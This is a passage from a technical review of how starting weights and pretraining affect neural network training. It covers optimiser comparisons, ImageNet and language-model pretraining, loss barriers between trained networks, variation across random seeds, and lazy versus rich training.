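The best evidence that pretraining helps optimisation came from the deep autoencoders with a narrow middle layer that Hinton and Salakhutdinov trained in 2006. In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) trained the networks on the same three tasks (synthetic curves, handwritten digits and faces), but from random weights and with a stronger optimiser.

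Martens argued that gradient descent on these networks gets stuck in long, narrow valleys that merely look like local minima. A loss with two weights shows the problem:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100x^2 + 0.01y^2\right).$$

With a learning rate above 0.02, $x$ overshoots further at every step. At 0.01, $x$ reaches zero in one step, but $y$ shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. If most of the remaining improvement lies along $y$, the training curve looks flat. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, so on this loss it reaches the bottom in one step.

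Newton's method normally requires the whole Hessian, which is far too large to store for a deep network. Hessian-free optimisation requires only the product of the Hessian with a chosen direction, which takes about as much computation as one more gradient. Martens used many such products to work out each step. Martens also used an unusual random start in which each unit had only 15 non-zero incoming weights, so the units differed strongly from one another without saturating.

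These were the squared reconstruction errors on two of the tasks:

| Start and optimiser | Curves, training | Curves, test | Digits, training | Digits, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, nonlinear conjugate gradient (as in 2006) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.31 | 2.72 |
| Random, Hessian-free | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 2.78 |
| Pretrained, Hessian-free | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.63 | 2.46 |

With the stronger optimiser, networks with random and pretrained starting weights fitted the training data equally well, and both did much better than the 2006 method. Pretraining still made training faster but was no longer necessary for a good fit. This is strong evidence that the earlier networks had stalled at points where a better optimiser could have kept improving the fit.

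On the digits, the pretrained network generalised better at almost the same training error, as Erhan and colleagues had found for classifiers. Adding a penalty on the squared weights lowered both networks' test errors, but the pretrained network's was still lower, at 2.28 against 2.55. On the curves, pretraining made no difference to test error. Martens's optimiser therefore removed the optimisation benefit of pretraining on both tasks, but a regularisation benefit remained on the digits.

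Three years later, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* that a much simpler optimiser, gradient descent with strong momentum, was nearly as good. Momentum speeds up movement along the floor of a valley in the loss surface. With a momentum coefficient of $\mu$, steps can grow to $1/(1-\mu)$ times their normal size, which is 100 times for $\mu = 0.99$. They mostly got the best results with Nesterov's version, which computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the weights.

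They reported only training errors, because their subject was optimisation:

| Start and training | Curves | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martens's random start, no momentum | 0.48 | 2.1 | 36.4 |
| Glorot's random start, tanh units, 1.7 million steps | 0.16 | 0.9 | not given |
| Martens's random start, Nesterov momentum | 0.074 | 0.73 | 7.7 |
| Martens's random start, improved Hessian-free method | 0.058 | 0.69 | 7.5 |

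The second row comes from a 2011 paper by Chapelle and Erhan, the same Erhan who had led the pretraining study. Using Glorot's rule and ordinary stochastic gradient descent, they beat the results that Hinton and Salakhutdinov had obtained with pretraining. Even the first row, with no momentum at all, has a lower error on the curves than the pretrained network in Martens's comparison. (The digits are harder to compare, because Martens stopped those runs early to limit overfitting.)

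The scale of the random weights mattered a lot. On the curves dataset, doubling it raised the error only from 0.074 to 0.083, but quadrupling it raised the error to 0.35. Halving it gave an error of 16, meaning that training had failed. Sutskever and colleagues concluded that earlier attempts to train deep networks from random weights had probably failed because of poor initialisation.

### Test error in rectifier networks

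For classifiers, the important change was the activation function. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, trained networks with and without denoising-autoencoder pretraining on four image datasets. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used NORB, which contains pictures of toys on cluttered backgrounds, and NISTP, a set of distorted characters in 62 classes. Most of the networks had three hidden layers. These were the test errors:

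| Units and start | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NORB | NISTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 50,000 | 50,000 | 233,172 | about 82 million |
| Tanh, random | 1.57% | 52.62% | 19.29% | 36.46% |
| Tanh, pretrained | 1.16% | 50.79% | 17.66% | 35.89% |
| Rectifier, random | 1.43% | 50.86% | 16.40% | 32.64% |
| Rectifier, pretrained | 1.20% | 49.96% | 16.46% | 32.86% |

Pretraining helped the tanh networks on every dataset. It helped the rectifier networks only on the two smallest, and by about half as much. On the two largest, the randomly initialised rectifier networks beat even the pretrained tanh networks.

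Glorot and colleagues suggested that rectifiers may help training find better minima. Test errors alone cannot confirm this, since better generalisation and a better fit to the training data would both lower them. Nair and Hinton, however, had found pretraining useful for rectifiers. They reported that pretraining with restricted Boltzmann machines reduced error on NORB from 17.6% to below 16%.

These studies allow only a rough estimate of how much of the 2010 advantage came from the weak baseline, because none of them reran Erhan's deep sigmoid classifiers from a well-scaled random start. On MNIST, pretraining lowered the error by 0.40 points in Erhan's two-layer networks, by 0.41 in the three-layer tanh networks and by 0.23 in the rectifier networks. Perhaps half of the benefit on this small dataset was a real improvement in generalisation.

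In speech recognition, researchers first attributed the success of deep networks to pretraining, then found that networks with random starting weights did equally well when there was enough labelled speech. By 2013, layer-by-layer pretraining had lost its main purpose.

### The same dispute over ImageNet

In computer vision, developers still usually built systems for tasks such as finding and outlining objects from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Unlike unsupervised pretraining, this method uses labels and trains all the layers together, but it raises the same question of whether the starting weights improve the final network or only let training reach the same result sooner.

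He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained object detectors from random weights and found that they caught up with pretrained ones if trained for long enough, even with a tenth of the usual training images. Pretraining sped up early training but did not necessarily improve the final accuracy. The usual training schedules had been too short for random starts, so the comparison had again favoured pretraining.

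Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They accepted that pretraining may not raise ordinary accuracy, but found that pretrained networks were more accurate when the training data contained wrong labels and when tested on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Accuracy on adversarial examples rose by about ten percentage points over the previous best. The networks' confidence was also better calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time.

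These findings are compatible, because starting from pretrained weights can leave a network's test score unchanged but still change how it behaves on inputs that the test set does not cover.

### Why pretraining came back with language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. For a text $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

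averaged over the training texts. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss, and at 0.5 it adds 0.69. Every token in ordinary text serves as a free label, so the supply of training examples is enormous.

Language-model pretraining is also unsupervised, but it trains all the layers at once. It backpropagates a single loss from the top, so the lower layers learn whatever helps the whole network to predict. In the layer-by-layer method of 2006, each layer had its own task, and nothing ensured that what it preserved would be useful to the layers above.

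Training a whole network at once only works if error signals can reach its earliest layers. Careful random weights, residual connections and normalisation had solved that problem by the time large language models arrived. Layer-by-layer pretraining was largely a way to make deep networks trainable, whereas language models can already be trained from random weights, and pretraining is useful because of what they learn from the text.

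Pretraining also now makes up a larger share of training. In Erhan's longest experiment, unsupervised training took up a quarter of the updates. Language models often pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens and acquire most of their capabilities at that stage, according to *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning then starts from a network that can already do most of what its developers want, so its advantage over random weights is hardly disputed.

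### Learned starts for pretraining itself

Researchers have asked whether pretraining, which begins from random weights, would also benefit from learned starting weights. In an extra stage they call pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on synthetic sequences that contain no language. Pretraining on ordinary text then starts from the resulting weights.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on formal languages, sets of strings that follow exact rules, before training them on ordinary text. The language most widely adopted in later work interleaves several types of bracket, and every opening bracket must eventually be closed. In a model with a billion weights, trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of text, this first stage cut the tokens needed to reach the same loss by 33%. Lee and colleagues instead used neural cellular automata, grids of symbols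 in which a small random network repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. A first stage of 164 million tokens from these grids improved later language modelling by up to 6%, more than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text did.

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of the cellular-automata experiments with a 400-million-weight model and about 9 billion tokens of text. They found that pre-pretraining improved perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by 5.4%. They then changed the standard deviation of the initial token embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, from 1 to 0.02. This change alone improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0%, and the gap between the two methods disappeared.

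This experiment did not retune the amount of synthetic data for the new initialisation, so it does not prove that the method is useless. Further experiments tuned both sides of the comparison, including the choice of random start. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and cellular automata still helped. With a billion tokens, they made no difference beyond the variation between seeds if the model had the best random start, but still seemed to help if it had a worse one. A learned start can therefore look useful in comparison with a poorly chosen random start, even when the model has enough text that the real benefit has gone.

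The value of 0.02 is not always the right choice. The best random start at a billion tokens used embeddings with a standard deviation of 1, different scaling elsewhere, and zeros in the last weights of each residual branch.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for a lasting benefit. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights, starting with 500 steps on bracket sequences. For models with 3 billion weights, the average score on ten benchmarks was still 1.2 or 1.6 points higher than without this stage after 100 billion tokens, depending on the training text. On one mixture of text, the model with the synthetic start scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion weights, the average gain was 0.6 points.

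Extra training steps do not explain the gains. When Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the brackets with 500 steps of ordinary text, the average score changed by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. Scores on a grammar test rose in some cases and fell in others, so the brackets do not seem to teach grammar, contrary to what Hu and colleagues had proposed. The models did become better at retrieving words from earlier in a text, which resembles matching a closing bracket to its opening one.

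The two 2026 studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Stern and colleagues mainly measured the loss on held-out text, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores. However, Stern and colleagues also trained an 881-million-weight model on 50 billion tokens and found no benefit on either measure. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most of their configurations only once and did not vary the random initialisation, although changing it removed the gain in the other study. A small lasting benefit is plausible, but it still needs to be tested against a better random start.

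### When a learned start helps

Pretrained starting weights help most when labels are scarce. On the NORB image dataset, Glorot and colleagues found that pretraining greatly improved rectifier networks when few images were labelled, but the advantage shrank as they added labels and disappeared when they used all the labels. They also trained networks to predict star ratings from restaurant reviews, using 10,000 labelled reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones. The typical error was 0.746 stars with pretraining and at least 0.833 without it.

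The first task must also have something in common with the second. One of Yamaguchi and colleagues' synthetic tasks was removing repeated symbols from a list. Models that started from it scored 7.2 points lower on average than models with random starts, even after training on 21 billion tokens of text. The researchers suggest that this task only requires keeping track of which symbols have appeared, while the useful tasks require finding a particular earlier position. That explanation is a guess based on four tasks, but the result shows that a learned start can be much worse than a random one.

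Limited compute is a reason to use a learned start only if obtaining that start takes little compute. Developers could reuse one ImageNet network as the start for many different tasks, so each saved training time without repeating the pretraining. Training on the bracket sequences took Yamaguchi and colleagues about 1% of the compute of a long run. But when Stern and colleagues took the compute for the synthetic stage out of a fixed budget, including that stage never beat using the whole budget for text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

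## How much the random draw decides

Glorot's and He's rules each specify a distribution of starting weights, and each network starts from one random draw from that distribution. The comparisons so far have mostly been between distributions, or between random starts and learned ones, so they don't show how much depends on the draw. Different draws could lead to different minima, but the trained networks might still behave alike.

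Erhan and colleagues trained networks from hundreds of random seeds. Their results suggested that different starts lead to different end points with fairly similar test errors, at least in shallow networks. Later researchers developed a more direct way to compare end points, and some have repeated the full pretraining of language models with different seeds.

### Comparing two minima

Erhan and colleagues compared networks by their outputs because reordering a layer's units changes the weights but not the function. Two runs could therefore learn the same function and still end up far apart in weight space. A layer of $k$ units has $k!$ possible orders. For a network with three layers of 512 units, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of equivalent arrangements at about $10^{3498}$.

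Researchers therefore look at the loss between the two networks. They move in a straight line from one set of weights, $w_A$, to the other, $w_B$, and calculate the loss barrier, which is the largest rise above the level that the two ends would predict:

$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)w_A + \alpha w_B\big) - (1-\alpha)L(w_A) - \alpha L(w_B)\Big].$$

If the loss barrier along the straight line between two trained networks is close to zero, researchers usually treat the networks as sharing a basin. This use of the word is looser than in "basin of attraction", which means the set of starting points that lead to a given solution, because it refers to the shape of the loss around trained networks. The line has to be straight because curved paths of low loss seem to connect almost any two trained networks, so finding one reveals little.

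The order of the units affects the barrier too. Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two rectifier units without biases. The first unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has −1 for both. The output is $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$, which equals $x$. Swapping the units gives a second network that also outputs $x$. But halfway between the two networks, all four weights are zero, and so is the output. If the task is to output $x$, both networks are perfect, but the barrier between them equals the average of $x^2$ and disappears when the units are swapped back.

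### Lining up the units

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained with stochastic gradient descent would share a single basin if their units were put in the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on pairs of networks trained with different starting weights and different data orders. Their fastest method reorders one network's units a layer at a time to make their weights as similar as possible to the other's, and repeats this across the layers until nothing changes. Finding the best order for all layers together is intractable, but this approximation takes seconds to minutes.

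On MNIST, reordering removed the barrier completely. On CIFAR-10, it did so for ResNet-20, a small image network with residual connections, but only after Ainsworth and colleagues made the network many times wider than usual. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%. A remaining barrier does not refute the conjecture, because a better order might exist among the vast number that nobody has tried.

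The conjecture applies only to weights reached by training, not to every set of weights that fits the data. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two perfect solutions that no reordering could connect without a barrier. They also failed to find barrier-free lines between networks early in training, so the similarity seems to develop as the networks learn.

Some changes other than reordering also preserve a network's function. For example, one can double a rectifier unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed a wider set of such changes and found lines with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers, and between independently trained GPT-2 models. *BUMP* (2026) describes this as the first such result for transformers.

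However, a low barrier does not always mean that two networks have reached the same solution. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of networks 16 or 32 times their usual width without first aligning their units. The averaged networks were only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and after a correction to the networks' confidence, the loss barriers were below 0.1. Shuffling one network's units at random before averaging did little harm.

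Ito and colleagues explain this by showing that each network uses only a few of the many directions available in a very wide layer. The two sets of weights therefore hardly interfere, and the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of the two, so two quite different solutions could pass the barrier test. The results on reordering still suggest that many draws lead to equivalent minima in wide networks, but this is much less certain at ordinary widths.

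### One changed weight

The starting weights alone do not always decide which basin training reaches. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of image classifiers from identical starting weights but with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. For every network except a small one on MNIST, the error halfway along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights rose to the level of random guessing, so the two runs had ended in different basins.

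Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network for a while before copying it and giving the copies different data orders. If they waited long enough before copying, the copies ended in the same basin. This took only 3% of the training time for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Copies made later had less time left to separate, but giving them a full-length training run did not change the result. In these experiments, the order of the data could therefore change the basin only early in training.

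Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed this remaining source of randomness. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and made a small change to the copy's weights. They then trained both to the end on the same examples in the same order, with the same image alterations, so any difference between the two trained networks had to come from that change.

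When Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights of a ResNet-20 at the start of training, a disturbance 0.01% of the size of the starting weights was enough to produce a large barrier. Changing a single weight out of about 270,000 was also enough. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a disturbance a tenth of the size of the starting weights still led to a barrier.

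The two networks had probably learned somewhat different functions, rather than the same features in a different order. Reordering one network's units to match the other's did not lower the barrier between them, even though this method usually lowers it somewhat for networks with unrelated starts. Pairs with higher barriers also differed more in their internal signals. Neither test is conclusive, since a better reordering may exist.

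Kwok and colleagues named the effect after the butterfly of chaos theory, but the comparison is loose because small differences in a chaotic system at first grow exponentially, and neither the distance between the networks nor the barrier did. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training made networks less sensitive, as did larger batches and a wider, shallower design. Combining the wider design with the slower increase still left barriers when the disturbance came at the very beginning.

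Erhan and colleagues' picture of basins therefore needs amending. The basins of attraction around a random start must be extremely finely divided, since changing one weight can move a network from one to another, and they also depend on the order of the data. If everything else stays fixed, the starting weights do in principle decide the outcome, but nobody could use this to pick a draw that leads to a good minimum.

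### Fine-tuning from shared weights

Pretrained weights are much more stable starting points than random ones. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and rough sketches. Pairs that started from the same ImageNet weights ended with no barrier between them, while pairs that started from random weights had one even when both networks used the same random weights.

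The fine-tuned pairs had also learned similar features. On chest X-rays, the similarity between their first-layer outputs, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.67, compared with 0.002 for randomly initialised pairs. For a later layer, the scores were 0.41 and 0.0004. The fine-tuned networks also tended to make the same mistakes. Fine-tuning apparently begins after the sensitive early period, which fits the earlier finding of Erhan and colleagues that changing the first labelled examples had less effect on pretrained networks.

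Kwok and colleagues confirmed that pretrained networks can withstand far larger disturbances than random ones, though the margin depended on the tasks. A network pretrained to sort photographs into 100 classes and fine-tuned on 10 was more stable than one pretrained on 10 classes and fine-tuned on 100. More pretraining usually helped in their image experiments, but the longest-trained of three versions of the language model BERT was the least stable on two of the five tasks. It was also less accurate on those two, and Kwok and colleagues suspect that it had fitted its pretraining text too closely.

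Language models can also land in different basins without any deliberate disturbance. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined BERT models fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the random initial weights of a new output layer. They fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between the groups.

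The groups had learned different ways to do the task. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but models in the smaller group tended to accept such pairs because the words mostly overlapped. Models in the larger group relied more on sentence structure, though they also used a shortcut and tended to accept any second sentence that formed a grammatical part of the first.

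Juneja and colleagues found similar groups among models that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. During fine-tuning, some models near the boundary between groups drifted into the larger one, but those in the middle of a group became more firmly part of it, and longer training would probably not have changed their approach. Starting from the same pretrained weights therefore narrows the range of outcomes but doesn't always reduce it to one.

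### The same score, different answers

Juneja and colleagues' sentence models did not differ only on specially designed tests, since the two groups also had somewhat different scores on ordinary examples. Other networks differ much more clearly on unusual inputs than on the standard test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images, with different seeds and different distributions for the new weights. They tested both sets on ImageNet, on altered ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. These were the average accuracies, with standard deviations across networks:

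| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's ImageNet score barely predicted its accuracy on the altered images. Even on ImageNet, where the networks' scores were nearly identical, two of them gave different answers for 16% of the images on average.

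These are poor minima that do not show up on the usual test set, and they can have practical consequences. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random weights at the start of fine-tuning. The networks' performance varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the usual test set. BERT models that worked out whom a pronoun referred to all had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on which occupations are mostly male or female.

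Language-model pretraining also combines stable averages with unstable details. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, nearly all the seeds improved at about the same rate and reached similar accuracy. The two clear exceptions were 410-million-weight models whose loss jumped suddenly during training.

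The individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25%, as with random guesses among four options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean two models gave the same answer 62.5% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the probabilities behind such answers. For two Pythia models of the same size that have read the same text, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence

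$$\sum_s p_A(s)\,\log\frac{p_A(s)}{p_B(s)},$$

where $p_A(s)$ and $p_B(s)$ are the probabilities that the models give to token $s$ coming next. The divergence is zero if the models make identical predictions.

The difference between the models hardly changed in the first 16 steps, when each model still gave every token about the same probability. From then until step 256, the models became more alike because they were all learning how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they became less alike as they began to use the preceding text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

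The loss fell throughout, even while the models' predictions grew less alike, because models can improve in different ways. For example, two models might both give the correct word a probability of 1% at first, and later give it 30% and 60%. Both have improved, but their predictions differ more than before.

The seed mattered most for rare tokens, on which the models disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. They agreed well on common words such as "the" and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds, including one of the two for which the 410-million-weight model failed, so they may have slightly underestimated how much models of that size agree when training succeeds.

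### Skills that only some runs learn

For some tasks, the difference between seeds is closer to all or nothing. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned to add longer numbers and one of runs that mostly had not.

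Such clusters can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 0%. If a larger model raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trained one model of each size might conclude that the skill requires the larger one. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs mostly increased gradually with size. But there was a true minimum depth, since models with a single layer never succeeded, however wide they were.

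Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 runs scored near 0% on new questions, while others scored 25% or more. When they made up over 20%, every run scored roughly 25% or more. In a model three times as large, 10% was enough for every run to reach that level.

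Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so successful runs had mainly learned to answer in the right format. Zhao and colleagues also found that the clusters did not come from marking each answer simply right or wrong, because the loss on the exam questions fell into clusters too. The ordinary training loss did not, so the split between runs was not visible in it.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the ten-seed Pythia models. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and the others learned it abruptly at very different points in training. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights succeeded, and larger models generally learned the task earlier.

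Solving it requires attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. One head can link each token to the one before it, and another can then find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. These heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text before the ability appeared, then switched to the useful pattern within one or two saved versions of the model.

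Baherwani and colleagues tested whether this switch caused the improvement. They took the last saved version without the ability and made up to 16 of its attention heads attend to the same tokens as in the next version, changing nothing else. This produced most of the next version's performance, so the earlier version had mainly lacked attention to the right tokens. They judged each ability on a single prompt, which makes the exact time of learning somewhat arbitrary, but they report similar results with several prompts.

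In artificial tasks where only a few earlier tokens matter, the models also learned in sudden steps, and models trained from different seeds learned the parts in different orders. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the attention towards the correct tokens from the beginning, learning became smooth and almost immediate. The random timing probably arises because a head gets little useful gradient until it happens to attend to roughly the right place, and how soon this happens depends on the details of the run.

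Some parts of a transformer appear at more predictable times. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measured when models formed heads that continue repeated sequences, using three seeds for each of six settings. The timing varied by about 2% to 16% between seeds, much less than between settings of batch size and text length. The general mechanism may form on a regular schedule, while the ability to apply it to a particular kind of sequence depends more on the seed. But three seeds per setting are too few to rule out an occasional late run.

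### Starting weights or data order

In the Pythia runs, the seed changes the starting weights, the data order and which documents share a training sequence, although Baherwani and colleagues describe the models as differing in initialisation. The differences between the models therefore reflect randomness in training as a whole, and we cannot tell from these runs how much of the difference comes from the starting weights.

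Frankle and colleagues showed that changing the data order alone can lead training to different basins, and Kwok and colleagues showed the same for tiny changes to the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly between seeds for language models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed. Perplexity was fairly stable, as in other studies.

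Whether the initial weights or the data order matters more probably depends on what one measures. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text contributed most to learning at each stage of Pythia's training. Changing either the weights or the data order left the broad pattern the same, though changing the data order seemed to have slightly more effect. Dodge and colleagues, by contrast, concluded in 2020 that the two contribute about equally to differences between fine-tuned language models.

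The starting weights and the data order may not make separate contributions. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) first paired each of seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for most of the variation in how well the fine-tuned networks generalised, and its effect persisted among networks with the same pretraining loss. The study then combined the starting weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from every other seed, and pretrained a network from each of the 90 new combinations.

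A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order would do with other starting weights (0.02). The good seeds owed their results to a particular combination of weights and data order. The estimates are rough because each combination was run only once, but the result is what one would expect if early training is as sensitive as Kwok and colleagues found. Starting weights that did well with one data order would then be no more likely than any others to do well with a different one.

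### Stable averages and the effect of scale

Overall scores can be stable even if each skill depends heavily on the seed. Suppose a model could learn 1,000 skills, each with probability one half and independently of the others. Most runs would learn between about 470 and 530, so their overall scores would be close, but any two runs would differ on about 500 skills. Real skills are not independent and many are certain to appear, but the same averaging explains how the Pythia models could have similar accuracy but only moderate agreement. It also explains why a tiny change to one weight can alter the solution without making the network noticeably better or worse on average.

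Scale makes several of these differences smaller. Wider networks have lower barriers between them, and larger language models make more similar predictions and learn a given skill earlier and more reliably. But larger models may also learn skills that smaller ones never do, and at first they might do so only with some seeds, so results on harder tasks would still depend on the seed.

More capacity can even make the outcomes more extreme. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. On examples where the two rules gave different answers, most three-layer models scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models consistently applied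 the correct rule and scored 100%, but with some seeds they consistently applied the shortcut and scored 0%.

Scale does not prevent failed runs either, since both outliers among the Pythia models were of the largest size. But some effects are large enough to persist when the seed changes. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried three seeds with 3 billion weights, each changing both the starting weights and the data order, and the benefit of their synthetic training stage was about the same for all three.

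Evidence about larger models is limited because repeating their training is expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of ten models with 7 billion weights, but the experiments that used hundreds of seeds and found clusters of success and failure trained much smaller networks. In the Qwen experiments, Zhao and colleagues avoided this expense by randomising only the top of a pretrained model. Those runs shared most of their starting weights, so they could differ less than models trained from scratch.

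## The size of the starting weights and the kind of solution learned

Changing the random seed can change which solution a network reaches, but nobody can predict how. The initialisation scale, the overall size of the random starting weights, has a more predictable effect. When many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, large starting weights tend to lead to one kind of solution and small ones to another, and the two kinds can generalise very differently.

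### Lazy and rich training

While a network's weights $w$ stay close to their starting values $w_0$, its output for an input $x$ is approximately

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0, x)$ measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. In this approximation the responses never change, so they act as fixed features of the input, and training only adjusts how much each one contributes, as in linear regression. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called training "lazy" if the approximation stays accurate until the end. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features themselves.

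Two weights are enough to show both regimes. Let the output be $p^2 - q^2$ and the target 1, and start both weights at $\alpha$, so that the output starts at zero. Gradient descent with very small steps increases $p$ and decreases $q$. If $\alpha = 10$, training ends at about $p = 10.025$ and $q = 9.975$. Each weight has changed by only 0.25%, and so has the slope of the output with respect to $p$, which is $2p$. If $\alpha = 0.1$, training ends at about $p = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, and the slope has grown tenfold.

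Large weights need to move so little because the output is already very sensitive to them. Raising $p$ and lowering $q$ by $\delta$ changes the output by $4\alpha\delta$, so a change of $1/(4\alpha)$ is enough. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues derived a general criterion. Training is lazy if

$$\kappa = \lVert f(w_0) - y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert \nabla^2 f(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert \nabla f(w_0)\rVert^2}$$

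is much smaller than 1, where $y$ is the target. In the example $\kappa = 1/(4\alpha^2)$, which is 0.0025 for the large start and 25 for the small one. The criterion also requires the initial output to be modest, because large weights that produce a large initial error have further to go. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazy too, without enlarging any weights. So does widening every layer under the standard scaling, which muP is designed to prevent.

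Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of image networks used in practice. On CIFAR-10, a wide VGG-11 network classified 89.7% of test images correctly with normal training and 61.7% when a very large output multiplier made it lazy. A wide ResNet fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. These networks evidently owe much of their accuracy to learning features. But the lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, so this experiment does not compare solutions that fit the training data equally well.

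### One equation with two answers

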